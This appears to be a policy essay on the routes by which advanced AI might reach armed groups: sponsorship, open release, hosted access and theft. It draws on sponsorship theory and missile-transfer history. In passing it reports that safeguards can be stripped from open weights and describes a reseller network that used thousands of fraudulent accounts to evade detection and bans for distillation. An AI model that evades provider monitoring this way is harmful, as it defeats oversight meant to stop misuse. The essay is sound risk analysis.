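# State Sponsorship and Open Release as Routes for Advanced AI to Reach Armed Groups

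## Sponsors, armed groups and the routes by which AI can reach them

Rebel movements, militias and terrorist organisations have long received weapons, money and training from foreign governments. They also buy, capture and steal equipment, and build their own. They can now acquire advanced artificial intelligence too. A friendly government could give it to them, but they could also download a model that a company has released publicly, or open an account with a commercial service under a false name. Policymakers need to know which of these routes matters most, because a measure that blocks one may leave the others open.

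### Armed groups and sponsors

An armed group is an organisation outside state control, or only partly under it, that uses organised violence for political ends. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which negotiates with such groups to reach civilians, uses a wider definition that covers any non-state group able to cause violence of humanitarian concern, whether or not its aims are political. By this definition, the ICRC knew of more than 380 groups in 2025, over 130 of them legally parties to an armed conflict (Bamber-Zryd, 2025, *ICRC engagement with armed groups in 2025*).

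Armed groups differ widely in their means. In the ICRC's survey, a quarter of the groups fully controlled territory and half collected taxes. About 90% used infantry weapons and explosives, roughly a third had missile or artillery systems, and 12% used drones or other aerial weapons. A movement that taxes a province can pay engineers and run a workshop, which a cell of a dozen people usually can't do. The same AI model may therefore be much more useful to one group than to another.

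A sponsor is a state that knowingly gives an armed group weapons, money, training, shelter or services. One older example, mentioned in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026), is Libya's supply of weapons to the Irish Republican Army. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research group that catalogues outside support in wars, applies a stricter test. Its *UCDP External Support Dataset (ESD) Codebook* (Meier, 2022) counts only militarily relevant help that an outside party gives deliberately to bring one side closer to victory. This includes weapons, training, funding, intelligence and access to territory, but not help that results from a state's weakness, such as a border it cannot police. Governments seldom admit to arming rebels, and the codebook has a separate entry for support that many people alleged but nobody could confirm.

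A state that tolerates an armed group, rather than sponsoring it, gives the group nothing but fails to act against it, although the line between the two is blurred. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, al-Qaeda recruited and raised money in Germany with little interference, and many Saudis financed it without obstruction from the Saudi government, according to Brookings' *Passive sponsors of terrorism*. The political scientist Daniel Byman treats such passivity as a kind of support. His six categories, listed in a review in Middle East Quarterly, range from strong supporters with ample resources to passive supporters, who deliberately ignore a group's activities, and unwilling hosts.

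The broad view of sponsorship, which includes toleration, is useful in counter-terrorism because a government that ignores a group's activities can help it as much as one that supplies rifles. The broad view works badly for AI because almost every government lets its residents download published models. If that counted as sponsorship, open release would be a form of sponsorship, and the two routes could not be compared.

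In a commercial sale, the seller wants money, has no stake in the buyer's cause and may not know who the buyer is. Tran's *Leveling the Battlefield* describes drug cartels using a $5,000 drone, which can lift about 35 pounds, to carry drugs and weapons across borders. Cartels fall outside the definition of an armed group because they fight for profit, but a militia can buy drones in the same way.

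A state's use of its own forces in disguise differs from sponsorship. In early 2014, Russian soldiers in uniforms without insignia took control of Crimea while Moscow denied that they were its troops, though President Putin later dropped the denial. Nothing had passed to an outside group, because the men and their equipment never left the Russian chain of command. Byman (2022), in *Understanding, and Misunderstanding, State Sponsorship of Terrorism*, argues that the US government's list of state sponsors should treat violence by a state's own clandestine agents separately. After an attack, however, it can be very hard to tell whether a state's own agents or a group it sponsors carried it out.

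### Models, weights and accounts

A general-purpose AI model can perform many kinds of task, from writing software to analysing documents. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. It stops being a frontier model when newer models surpass it, but it keeps all its abilities.

A model stores what it has learned in its weights, numerical parameters that, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), determine how it treats the different parts of its input. The weights are stored in one or more files. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model, though the largest models need much more than a laptop.

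Open release means publishing a model's weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Journalists and companies often call such models "open source", which is usually wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, notes that most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data, and some attach restrictive licences. An armed group has little reason to care about these restrictions, since it can run the model without the code or data and without complying with the licence.

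Two other features of open release matter far more to an armed group: users who hold the weights can much more easily strip out the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests, and the developer cannot take the model back. Websites that host downloads can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but a determined group can look for a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

A hosted model stays on its provider's computers, and users reach it through a chat application or an interface that lets their own software send requests. Because every request passes through the provider's systems, the provider can monitor use, refuse requests, repair faults for all users at once and close accounts. But it can act only against customers it has identified as a problem. Resellers buy access and sell it on, sometimes to people the provider has barred. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*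 (2026), from Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, describes one such network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its traffic with unrelated requests to avoid notice. When Anthropic closed one account, another took its place.

The customers in that case were AI laboratories that wanted Claude's answers as training material. Training one model on another's outputs, so that it acquires some of the other's abilities, is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic is an interested party describing its competitors, but the case does show that barred users can buy hosted access in bulk. The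 accused companies have large research staffs, so the case gives no reason to think that an armed group could carry out the training that followed.

### Four channels

A channel is a route by which a capability reaches an armed group. Four of them cover most of what could happen with AI.

A state sponsor could give an armed group model weights, pay for an account, lend it computing power, send an instructor or supply a weapon with AI built in. Sponsorship is the only route that requires someone in a government to decide that a particular group should have the capability. Sponsors have reasons to provide some things and withhold others.

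Open release requires no relationship between the supplier and the armed group. Once a developer releases a model, probably for reasons unrelated to any war, any group with an internet connection and the necessary hardware can obtain it. The Washington Institute's *Iran and the AI Threats We Cannot See* points to growing evidence that Iran and its proxies use open-weight models for warfare, repression and propaganda. A state and the militia it sponsors can both download the same models, so a militia's possession of one is, by itself, weak evidence that the state supplied it.

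Hosted access, bought directly or through a reseller, lets a group use a model without possessing it. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a cell in northern Yemen had used Claude to develop guidance and control software for rockets and missiles, work that would otherwise have needed a team of engineers. Naharnet's *Anthropic says Yemen fighters used AI to seek guided weapons* (2026) reports that the cell test-fired a guided rocket, that the test appears to have failed, and that the company had no evidence of an operational weapon. The case shows that fighters have tried hosted access for serious weapons work. It also shows the weakness of hosted access for them, since the provider could see what they were doing.

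Theft and leaks can give people access to a closed model's weights without the developer's consent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, but warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Those attackers are mostly states, so an armed group would more plausibly get a stolen model from a state or an online leak than steal one itself.

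These channels can combine. A state may steal a model and then give it to an armed group it sponsors, or a company may distil a hosted model and publish the result. In such chains, it is useful to identify the step without which the group would not have obtained the model, which may not be the last step.

### Objects, access and skill

"AI reaches an armed group" can mean at least three things, depending on what the group receives. These are close to the categories in the Uppsala codebook's phrase for military assistance, "materiel, knowledge, or services".

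An object is something the group holds, such as a missile, a drone or a file of model weights. After handing it over, the giver loses control of it, except through any locks or dependence on spare parts that the maker built in. The recipient can also pass it on, which is called retransfer.

An armed group can use an AI model without having a copy of it, through an account on a hosted service or permission to use a sponsor's computers. The group then depends on the provider's continued consent. This arrangement appeals to a sponsor because it can withdraw access, but it also leaves records on the sponsor's machines, which is a drawback for a government that wants to deny its involvement.

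Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing or from a teacher and find hard to write down. Kempkey and colleagues argue that conflict zones add this knowledge to anything a group can download: how to use a technology under real conditions, get past countermeasures and fit it into existing tactics. They cite drone attacks by Mexican cartels, which rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, with 260 in the first half of 2023. People linked to cartels were later reported to have joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn drone flying. Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that the rise in attacks came before those reports, so it cannot simply be attributed to the training. They also note that the transfers so far have involved human skill, not knowledge of AI.

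A sponsor's clients can pass skills to one another without the sponsor's direct involvement. Regional officials said in 2026 that operatives of the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that holds much of northern Yemen, had helped Iraqi militias carry out a swarm attack (Abdul-Zahra, 2026, *With Hezbollah battered, Iran's emerging proxy network of Houthis and Iraqi militias*).

A capable AI model can explain, correct and troubleshoot, so a group that obtains the model or access to it also gets some of the help it once needed from an instructor. It is unclear how much of an instructor's work models can replace, and the importance of sponsors depends largely on the answer. Instructors still matter if models replace only what was already in books, but if models replace most of their work, a sponsor has little left to offer beyond money, hardware and shelter.

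### Which comes first, and how much it adds

The question of which channel matters most conflates two questions: which channel is likely to deliver a given capability first, and how much each channel adds to what the group could get anyway.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a simple way to write both down. The model concerns a laboratory that must decide whether to publish a powerful system, and it treats the time until an outsider gets an adequate substitute as random. Each channel $j$ has a rate $\lambda_j$, roughly its chance of delivering per year. The outsider needs only one channel to succeed, so the arrival time is the shortest of the separate times:

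$$T = \min_j T_j, \qquad \text{average } T = \frac{1}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group would gain some capability through open release at a rate of 0.6 a year and through sponsorship at a rate of 0.2. The group then waits 1.25 years on average, and open release is the first route to provide the capability three times in four. Removing sponsorship would lengthen the average wait by five months, to about 1.67 years, while removing open release would lengthen it to five years.

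The first channel to reach an armed group does not necessarily add the most to what the group can do. A group may download a model but get little use from it until a sponsor sends an instructor, in which case the sponsor adds more than the download. Commey allows for this by defining a substitute as adequate only for a specified capability. A model good enough to find flaws in software may be useless for running an intrusion from start to finish, so the channels have to be compared separately for each capability.

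For the second question, let $q$ be the value of the capability to the group and $\lambda$ the combined rate of its existing channels. If someone now hands over the capability at once, the expected gain at a later date $t$ is

$$\Delta C = q\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

which is the full value multiplied by the chance that the group would still have been without it. In Commey's baseline a sophisticated adversary has a rate of 0.95, so it finds a substitute in a little over a year on average. An immediate release is then worth 39% of the full value to that adversary at the one-year mark and 15% at two years. For an actor with no other route the figure stays at 100%. These rates are assumptions and nobody has measured them for armed groups, which may fall anywhere between the two cases. Still, the formula brings out why a well-connected movement and an isolated cell can gain such different amounts from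 the same event.

The calculation assumes that the channels are independent, but real channels are not. A powerful open release might make a sponsor's gift pointless, or it might make a sponsor more willing to give, since the sponsor would no longer be giving away anything secret.

Policy writers use "marginal risk" for the danger a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible. Assessing this risk one channel at a time can mislead. If three channels would each deliver the same model within a year, closing any one of them changes little, so an analyst who considers each separately will conclude that none is worth closing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of a similar effect over time, in which a series of releases that each add an acceptable amount of risk together produce a large increase.

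### Missiles, drones and code

There are decades of evidence on how other technologies reach armed groups, but not on how AI models do. Three of these technologies are useful to compare because they differ in how hard they are to copy.

A shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile is a finished weapon made in a specialised factory. It can be fired only once, so a group that wants another must go back to a supplier. A drone is closer to a kit, because fighters can buy the parts, copy a design and improve on it, though this takes effort and some skill. Tran reports that researchers documented 440 cases of non-state actors using armed drones between 2016 and 2020. A cyber tool is code, so a group can copy it at almost no cost and still have the original.

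Downloaded weights are close to code in how easily they can be copied, but they are more like a drone to use, because they require hardware and someone with the right skills. A hosted model doesn't closely resemble any of the three items in the series. It is more like a sponsor's older services, such as intelligence or the use of a base, which are valuable only until the provider withdraws them.

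## Why states arm groups and what they hold back

A government can fight a war without sending its own army by arming rebels, and many governments have done so. Salehyan (2010), in *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations*, examined 285 rebel groups active since 1945. He found that 134 had an explicit or widely accepted link to a foreign government when their war began, and another 30 had an alleged one. Sixty-six countries had backed at least one group. But sponsors don't give rebels everything they own, and they decide what to hold back by much the same calculation they use to decide whether to help at all.

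### Delegating a war

Salehyan analyses sponsorship with principal-agent theory, treating the sponsor as the principal and the armed group as the agent. The theory covers any arrangement in which a principal hands a task to an agent whose interests differ from its own and whose conduct it cannot fully observe.

A state that sponsors an armed group pays for weapons and training but loses none of its own soldiers, so it faces less opposition at home. Local fighters know the ground and the people better than an invading army would, and the population may see them as more legitimate. Sponsors also tend to face few consequences abroad, partly because outsiders find it hard to establish how far a foreign government directs a local rebellion. When Colombian forces attacked a rebel base in Ecuador in March 2008, governments in the region promptly condemned the border violation but not Ecuador and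 Venezuela, despite evidence that both had supported the rebels.

In return, the sponsor gives up some control. It may pick the wrong group because it knows less about the leaders' competence and loyalty than they do, a problem called adverse selection. Once the group has its weapons, it may make little effort or pursue aims that the sponsor opposes, which Salehyan calls agency slack. Foreign support for the Congolese rebel Laurent Kabila illustrates both problems. Cuba sent Che Guevara to help him launch a rebellion in 1964, but Guevara advised against supporting him, partly because Kabila drank too much. Three decades later, Rwanda armed Kabila. He overthrew President Mobutu of Zaire, who had been equipping Rwandan rebels, and then expelled his Rwandan advisers and armed Rwandan insurgents himself.

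Sponsors try to limit such losses. They put leaders through long training to test their commitment, place advisers in the group's units and threaten to cut off supplies. But a captured adviser exposes the sponsor, and threats to cut off supplies stop working once the group can do without them. Salehyan suggests that sponsors may therefore give rebels enough to survive but not enough to win. Groups with several sponsors are even harder to discipline. One example is UNITA, an Angolan rebel movement that had support from the United States, South Africa and other African states. A sponsor can hide its role by sending weapons through a third country, but that country may have its own agenda. The sponsor then has two agents to control, which *Dealers and Brokers in Civil Wars* calls a double principal-agent problem.

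In *States in Disguise*, San-Akca studied 455 armed groups and argues that alliances between states and rebels result from strategic decisions on both sides. According to Insight Turkey's review of the book, her cases from 1945 to 2010 include 355 in which a state deliberately supported rebels and 342 in which rebels obtained support by default, without any government deciding to help. Principal-agent theory can explain only the deliberate cases, which are just over half of the total.

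*Agents of Destruction* (Byman and Kreps, 2010) applies principal-agent theory to state-sponsored terrorism. Byman and Kreps note that scholars usually study principals and agents to improve governance, but that the objective differs when the relationship is illicit. A government that wants to end a sponsorship would presumably like the sponsor and the armed group to trust each other less.

Sponsors provide much besides weapons. In *Deadly Connections*, Byman (2005) counted 30 instances of states giving terrorist groups training or operational help since the end of the Cold War, 30 of money, arms or logistics, and 27 of sanctuary. He considers money more vital than arms, which most terrorist groups can now buy. Sanctuary, in his view, is often the most important help. A government needs only territory to offer a haven, but closing one can take more military force than it has. A sponsor strong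 enough to expel a group has leverage over it. Libya and Iraq, for example, each alternately supported and expelled radical Palestinian groups such as the Abu Nidal Organization.

Sponsors use this hold to restrain their clients as well as to direct them. Pakistan adjusted the activities of Kashmiri militants in response to American pressure and the danger of all-out war with India. According to a Brookings summary of a talk by Byman (2012), a group that loses its sponsor may become more violent because it also loses the limits the sponsor imposed.

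### The decision as an inequality

A simple inequality captures the sponsor's choice about any particular weapon. The sponsor transfers it when

$$B > pR + qL$$

Here $B$ is the sponsor's gain from the transfer, $p$ is the chance that the victim identifies the sponsor, and $R$ is the sponsor's loss from the retaliation that would follow. The term $q$ is the chance that the group loses the weapon, defects or passes it on, and $L$ is the sponsor's loss if that happens. In *Delegating Terror*, Berkowitz (2018) built a principal-agent model of the decision to sponsor terrorism that likewise weighs benefits against losses, and tested it on a new dataset.

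The gain $B$ counts only what the transfer adds. A more exotic weapon may add little if a militia already achieves its aims with truck bombs, and so may a model that the militia could download without help. For $p$, identification means that the victim is sure enough to retaliate, whether or not its evidence would meet the legal tests of state control. The sponsor's decision depends on its own estimates throughout, so a leader who wrongly believes that he can hide will act as if $p$ were low.

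The numbers below are invented, and the unit is the gain from one consignment of rifles.

| Item | B | p | R | q | L | pR + qL | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rifles | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Transfer |
| Guided missiles | 6 | 0.6 | 6 | 0.3 | 5 | 5.1 | Transfer, narrowly |
| Nuclear weapon | 100 | 0.7 | 10,000 | 0.02 | 2,000 | 7,040 | Withhold |

The sponsor sends the rifles despite an even chance that they will go astray, because stray rifles do it little harm. The decision on the missiles is close and depends on how reliable the group is. If the chance of losing them rose from 30% to 50%, the expected harm would reach 6.1 and the sponsor would withhold them. Reliability hardly affects the decision on the nuclear weapon. Even with a very loyal group, the sponsor would hand it over only if it thought its chance of being identified was below 0.6%.

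Two omissions in the formula suggest that real sponsors hold back more than it implies. It treats leaders as indifferent to risk, but a ruler who could lose everything might refuse a gamble that looks favourable on average. It also compares a transfer only with doing nothing, but a state may prefer to use its own forces. Salehyan expects states to do so when the stakes are high and the need is urgent, because rebels are too hard to control.

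### The nuclear handoff

Lieber and Press (2013) argue in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* that the fear of a hostile state secretly giving terrorists a nuclear weapon is unfounded. American policymakers have long held this fear, and it helped to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The case is a demanding test of the inequality because no other weapon could do a sponsor's enemy so much damage.

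*States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, a policy brief from International Security, argues that a leader would give a group a nuclear weapon only if he expected to remain anonymous, because a leader who did not care about retaliation would probably launch the strike himself. He would also need a highly professional group that he had trusted for years. Iran would not stake its survival on Lashkar-e-Taiba, a group based in Pakistan, and Pakistan would not stake its own on Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement that Iran sponsors. But investigators would look for just such a long partnership. Few states sponsor terrorism, most terrorist groups have only one or two sponsors, and Pakistan was then the only sponsor with nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. Investigators who had identified the group would therefore have little trouble identifying the state.

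That leaves the question of whether they could identify the group. There has been no nuclear terrorist attack, so Lieber and Press studied conventional ones. The database they used covers more than 18,000 attacks between 1998 and 2008, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism*. Deadlier attacks were attributed more often. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) puts the rate at 40% for attacks that killed four people or fewer and 73% for those that killed more than 100. Lieber and Press report in a blog post, *The Sham of All Fears* (2013), that investigators traced 36 of the 37 attacks that killed ten or more people on the territory of the United States or a major ally. They credit ordinary intelligence work, such as intercepted calls, informants and tips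 from allies, more than laboratory analysis of nuclear material.

The 97% figure is based on only 37 attacks, so the underlying rate could plausibly be as low as about 86%. It also measures only whether investigators identified the group. The claim that they could then identify the sponsor rests on reasoning from the short list of suspects. Neither weakness would justify giving a group a nuclear weapon, because a leader would need to be nearly certain of escaping detection. Both matter much more for lesser weapons. Investigators failed to trace most of the attacks with few deaths, and dozens of states own the same rifles, so finding one does not identify the sponsor. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect restraint with nuclear weapons but a poor reason to expect it with small arms.

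Lieber and Press answer critics who ask about irrational leaders by saying that such a leader might well use the weapon himself, which would be a bigger problem than giving it to a group. This is convincing about a leader who doesn't care about retaliation, but less so about one who fears it and misjudges his chances of avoiding it. Lieber and Press's own conclusion depends on leaders understanding how likely detection is, so they urge American officials to stop understating their ability to trace an attack.

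Rogue officials are harder to dismiss. A reader of the blog post asked whether a state such as Pakistan or Iran could blame an attack on a semi-independent part of its security forces. Press replied that the plan would depend on the mercy of enraged enemies, and that anyone who proposed it to Iran's supreme leader would probably hang. Press's reply addresses a leader who only pretends to have lost control, but not an official who really acts alone. Leah (2013) raises that possibility in *Article Review 25* by mentioning the renegade Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan. Such an official keeps the gain while his country suffers most of the retaliation, so he may go ahead where his government would not.

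Press accepted that a rogue commander might get hold of a bomb if the Iranian government fell, but considered this separate from intentional transfer. The distinction is fair, but a regime close to collapse might also transfer a weapon on purpose. If its enemies are already invading, it has little left to lose from retaliation, so $R$ shrinks. Byman (2008), in *Iran, Terrorism, and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, generally expects Iran to be cautious but makes an exception for a truly grave threat such as an invasion. Deliberate transfer by a regime facing collapse is probably the most serious gap in the argument, because even a rational regime that judged its situation correctly might choose it.

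A government might also sell a weapon for money. In *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*, Litwak warns that North Korea, which is poor and has a history of illicit dealings, could sell a weapon or nuclear technology to a terrorist group. A seller doesn't need a long partnership with the buyer, so investigators would lose one of the clues that Lieber and Press rely on, though the seller would still face ruin if they identified it.

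The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation agrees that a deliberate handoff is very unlikely, but considers it a more realistic danger that a group could steal nuclear material and build a crude device. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) similarly judges that terrorists are more likely to seek materials and designs than to obtain a finished weapon. This does not refute Lieber and Press, who made no claim about theft, but it does mean that a sponsor's restraint keeps a capability from armed groups only if they have no other way to get it.

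### Iran's chemical weapons

By 2008, Byman writes, Iran had possessed chemical weapons for more than 15 years and had supported dozens of violent groups, but had not given chemical weapons to any of them. He argues that these weapons would have added little, because Iran's clients already killed effectively with truck bombs and assassinations. A chemical attack would also have brought swift retaliation against Iran, even if a proxy had carried it out. He adds that Iran's favoured clients were not actively seeking such weapons.

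This fits the inequality but tests it only weakly, because either the small gain or the large expected retaliation would have been enough to make Iran hold back. The groups also made no request, which makes the case harder to interpret because Iran had nothing to refuse.

A state that withholds its worst weapons from armed groups can still be generous with other support. Brookings' *State Sponsor of Terror* (2016) warns that Iran might step up its support for militants if having a nuclear weapon made it feel protected. That protection would lower $R$ in the inequality, making some conventional transfers worthwhile that had been too dangerous before.

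### What sponsors are likely to give

Leah also asks what determines which types of equipment a state will provide. The inequality suggests some answers, but nobody has measured its terms, and an analyst could choose values afterwards to fit almost any decision. A fair test must therefore compare two items a sponsor could have given to the same group, or two groups that could have received the same item. The American transfer of Stinger missiles to Afghan fighters and Iran's transfers of drones both allow such comparisons.

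Sponsors are likely to prefer giving away older weapons, because an enemy that captures one learns little and other states may own the same type, which makes the source harder to identify. This prediction would be wrong if sponsors regularly supplied their newest models when they had suitable older ones in stock. Evidence that they give away old weapons is weaker support than it seems, because old weapons are also cheap and a government that cared only about money would supply them too.

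Sponsors can be expected to hand over replaceable items more readily than scarce ones. A state that mass-produces a rocket can easily replace the ones it loses, but it may be unable to replace a secret technique that stops working once the enemy has studied it. If sponsors shared such techniques as freely as rockets, the damage from losing them would matter much less to sponsors than the inequality implies.

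A sponsor should also want to be able to withdraw its support later. If a weapon needs the sponsor's ammunition, spare parts or instructors, the group has a reason to stay loyal, and a defection does less damage because the weapon soon becomes useless. If a sponsor repeatedly supplied weapons that the group could maintain alone over equally effective ones that it could not, that would be evidence against this.

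Hard-to-trace items, such as foreign-made or unmarked weapons, should appeal to sponsors that fear exposure, though not all sponsors fear it. According to *Deadly Connections*, the leaders of Iran and of Taliban-ruled Afghanistan at times openly boasted of supporting terrorist groups. A government that denied involvement yet sent weapons with its own markings when it had anonymous ones available would be evidence against this prediction. The prediction is hard to test, however, because the best-hidden transfers are never recorded, so the known cases will make sponsors look more careless than they are.

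Finally, sponsors can be expected to give more sensitive help to groups that depend on them than to groups with other backers or their own income, because they can punish dependent groups. Among Iran's Palestinian clients, Byman describes Hamas as highly independent and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as far more willing to follow Iran's lead. On this prediction, Iran would trust Islamic Jihad with things that it would not give Hamas. The prediction would fail if Iran favoured Hamas instead and sponsors elsewhere also gave their most sensitive items to their most independent clients. Differences in competence can obscure the pattern, since a dependent group may be too weak to make good use of what it gets. Hezbollah was both loyal and capable, so Iran's generosity towards it does not show which quality mattered more.

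## Shoulder-fired missiles: the transfer of a finished weapon

Man-portable air-defence systems (MANPADS) are guided missiles that one or two people can carry and fire at an aircraft. Armed groups do not make their own, so every missile they hold was made in a state's factory, and investigators can often trace part of its path from there. This makes it unusually clear what sponsors hand over and how much reaches armed groups without any sponsor's consent.

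A typical system is a tube five or six feet long that weighs 33 to 42 pounds and can reach aircraft at about 15,000 feet, according to *Acquisition and Use of MANPADS Against Commercial Aviation*, a study from the research organisation RAND (Zeigler, Hou and colleagues, 2019). Most of these missiles home in on an aircraft's heat, so the operator doesn't have to steer them. The first generation dates from the late 1960s and includes the Soviet Strela-2, which NATO calls the SA-7. It generally has to chase its target from behind, and flares easily divert it. Later missiles can attack from any side, and the third and fourth generations, which analysts call advanced, are better at distinguishing flares from aircraft. Newer missiles are also easier to use.

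The hard part of making a shoulder-fired missile is fitting a heat sensor, a guidance system and a motor into a tube about three inches wide and getting them to work together against a fast target. Even the United States is taking a long time to develop a successor to its own missile, the Stinger. Trevithick's *Army Widens Stinger Surface-To-Air Missile Replacement Search* (2026) reports that Lockheed and Raytheon are developing rival designs, and Militarnyi's *Missile Must Cost Under $200,000* (2026) reports that the army now wants a third contender at under $200,000 a missile. Zeigler and colleagues estimate that up to 20 states can produce shoulder-fired missiles, while the Arms Control Association's *MANPADS at a Glance* gives more than 30. The estimates may differ in whether they count states that assemble or copy someone else's design.

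### Stingers for Afghanistan

After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States armed the Afghan rebels, the mujahideen, through Pakistan. For several years the CIA chose Soviet-designed weapons, including Strela-2s, so that the United States could deny its involvement. Sending Stingers would make that impossible because they were recognizably American. Opponents also feared that Soviet engineers would study a captured Stinger or that terrorists would acquire one. Supporters replied that the Soviet government already knew who was funding the rebels, so being able to deny involvement had little value.

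The Reagan administration approved the transfer in 1986. Senator Dennis DeConcini warned that a guerrilla with a Stinger could turn an American aircraft into a "bright orange inferno", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Troops Could Face Missiles U.S. Sent Afghanistan in '80s*. RANE's *Man-Portable Air Defense Systems* (2010) estimates that about 900 Stingers were supplied, though some other accounts give more than 2,000. The rebels used them to shoot down dozens of Soviet and Afghan government aircraft, according to *Persistent Perils* (Schroeder, 2024), a study for the Small Arms Survey, a research centre in Geneva.

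Writers disagree about whether the missiles changed the outcome of the war. *Afghanistan and The Stinger Myth* (The Diplomat, 2015) notes that many American Cold War hawks believe the Stinger forced the Soviet army out, and Giller (2026), in *Guerillas, MANPADs, and How to Shift a Conflict*, still describes its effect as "game-changing". The political scientist Alan Kuperman argued the opposite in *The Stinger Missile and U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* (1999), and the timing supports his view. The rebels fired their first Stingers in September 1986, and by November the Soviet leadership, which had been looking for a way out for some time, was already discussing a withdrawal within two years. Kuperman also argued that Soviet crews soon adapted, for example by using flares and flying higher. But pilots who fly higher give worse support to troops on the ground, so the missile could have helped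 the rebels a good deal without deciding the war. Whatever its actual effect, the American decision depended on what officials expected in 1986, and supporters of sending the missile expected a large effect.

The rebels also attacked civilian aircraft. Zeigler and colleagues compiled a list of 65 MANPADS attacks on civilian aircraft between 1973 and 2007, which killed more than 1,000 people. Seven took place in Afghanistan. The type of missile is known for three of these, and all three were Stingers. Another 22 attacks took place in Angola. Zeigler and colleagues attribute all of them to UNITA, which also received Stingers from the United States and used them in at least two of the attacks. This is a severe form of the agency problem, because the sponsor supplied the missiles for use against an enemy's air force and its clients fired some of them at civilian planes.

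After the Soviet withdrawal the CIA spent tens of millions of dollars trying to buy the missiles back. It is unclear how well this worked. A brief news item by Cole (1999), *Afghanistan*, put the number of Stingers left in the country at no more than 20. Two years later American intelligence believed that the Taliban alone had about 100, according to the Los Angeles Times. Even if correct, neither figure is enough to calculate a recovery rate, because the rebels fired some of the missing missiles and sold or gave away others. Slate reports that Afghan groups passed Stingers to rebels in Tajikistan, Chechnya and Algeria, and that Kuperman listed Somalia, Iraq and North Korea among the countries that acquired them. A buy-back also has a drawback, because every holder can learn from a generous offer how much the missile is worth.

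### Soviet designs and other sponsors

Other governments had started earlier. Schroeder recounts that in the early 1970s the Libyan leader Muammar Qaddafi supplied Strela-2s, then a recent design, that were part of the first documented plots to shoot down airliners. Soviet-backed Zimbabwean rebels carried out the deadliest attacks of that decade. In 1993 Russian-backed Abkhaz separatists attacked civilian aircraft in Georgia five times in three months.

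Iran is the most active sponsor in the recent record. In January 2013 Yemeni authorities stopped the *Jihan*, a ship that had sailed from Iran with weapons for the Houthis. Its cargo included 67 MANPADS components, among them 20 missiles. Five members of a United Nations panel concluded that the shipment violated the ban on Iranian arms exports, and three others concluded that it probably did. In 2018 the military wing of Hamas paraded launcher grips of the same Chinese design. Two of them had the same production year and lot number as a grip from the *Jihan*, and their serial numbers differed from its number by only nine and ten. Schroeder judges that Hamas's grips very probably came from Iran too. The markings on factory-made weapons provide evidence of who supplied them, and some recipients know this. Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another Iranian client, once displayed a launcher grip with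 markings that someone had made a poor attempt to paint over.

### Restraint in Syria

In Syria, unlike in Afghanistan, the same sponsor allowed the same rebels one kind of guided missile and refused them another. The Obama administration let American-made anti-tank missiles reach selected groups, but it would not supply MANPADS and pressed its allies not to supply them either. The likely reason is that a lost anti-tank missile mainly endangers vehicles near a battlefield, whereas a lost MANPADS could bring down an airliner far from the war. Washington may also have wanted to avoid a clash with Russia, but Russian aircraft did not join the war until 2015, several years after the refusal began. Fear of exposure cannot explain the difference, because either missile would have pointed to an American origin.

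Schroeder found no Western-made MANPADS outside government control in the Middle East and North Africa between 2015 and mid-2023, which suggests that the restraint went well beyond Syria.

The rebels got several dozen missiles anyway, in or around 2012. These were FN-6s, an advanced Chinese design. Officials and rebels told the New York Times that Qatar had bought them from Sudan and moved them through Turkey. Sudan denied it, but the production dates on the missiles were consistent with the account. One rebel commander complained that most of his did not work and that some had exploded, killing or wounding six of his men. Others worked, and in 2014 Islamic State fighters used an FN-6 to shoot down an Iraqi military helicopter. In 2016 the Lebanese authorities seized one from an arms trafficker with alleged links to an al-Qaeda affiliate.

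What the Americans had feared happened anyway, with missiles from another sponsor. American restraint probably meant that the rebels got fewer and worse missiles than they otherwise would have, but it could not stop them from getting missiles while a richer and less cautious backer was willing to send some.

### Libya's depots

Qaddafi lost control of his arsenal during the 2011 uprising. Zeigler and colleagues list more than 21,000 MANPADS for Libya, among the largest stockpiles outside the great powers. They drew on records of arms transfers and on defence reference works, so the figure probably reflects what Libya had acquired more than what remained. In March 2011, according to the Small Arms Survey, a depot at Ajdabiya was open to the rebels.

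Nobody decided to give these fighters anti-aircraft missiles or weighed the gain against the risk, as the transfer inequality assumes a sponsor will. The missiles went to whoever reached the depots first, and some soon left the country. In 2012 the Lebanese navy intercepted a ship from Libya carrying MANPADS that were probably bound for Syria. Schroeder's data are also consistent with leakage from Libyan depots. In four of the states he studied, the only MANPADS he found in the hands of armed groups or traffickers were Strela-2s, the type that made up most of the Libyan stock. All four (Algeria, Chad, Niger and Tunisia) border Libya. This is not proof, because Strela-2s are common across the region and Schroeder doesn't trace these ones to their source.

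Lost missiles also do not always reach armed groups in working order. In Niger and Tunisia he found only incomplete systems, and a missile without its launcher grip or battery cannot fire. In 2012, Syrian rebels seized 50 Strela-2s from a government base and found that none of them worked.

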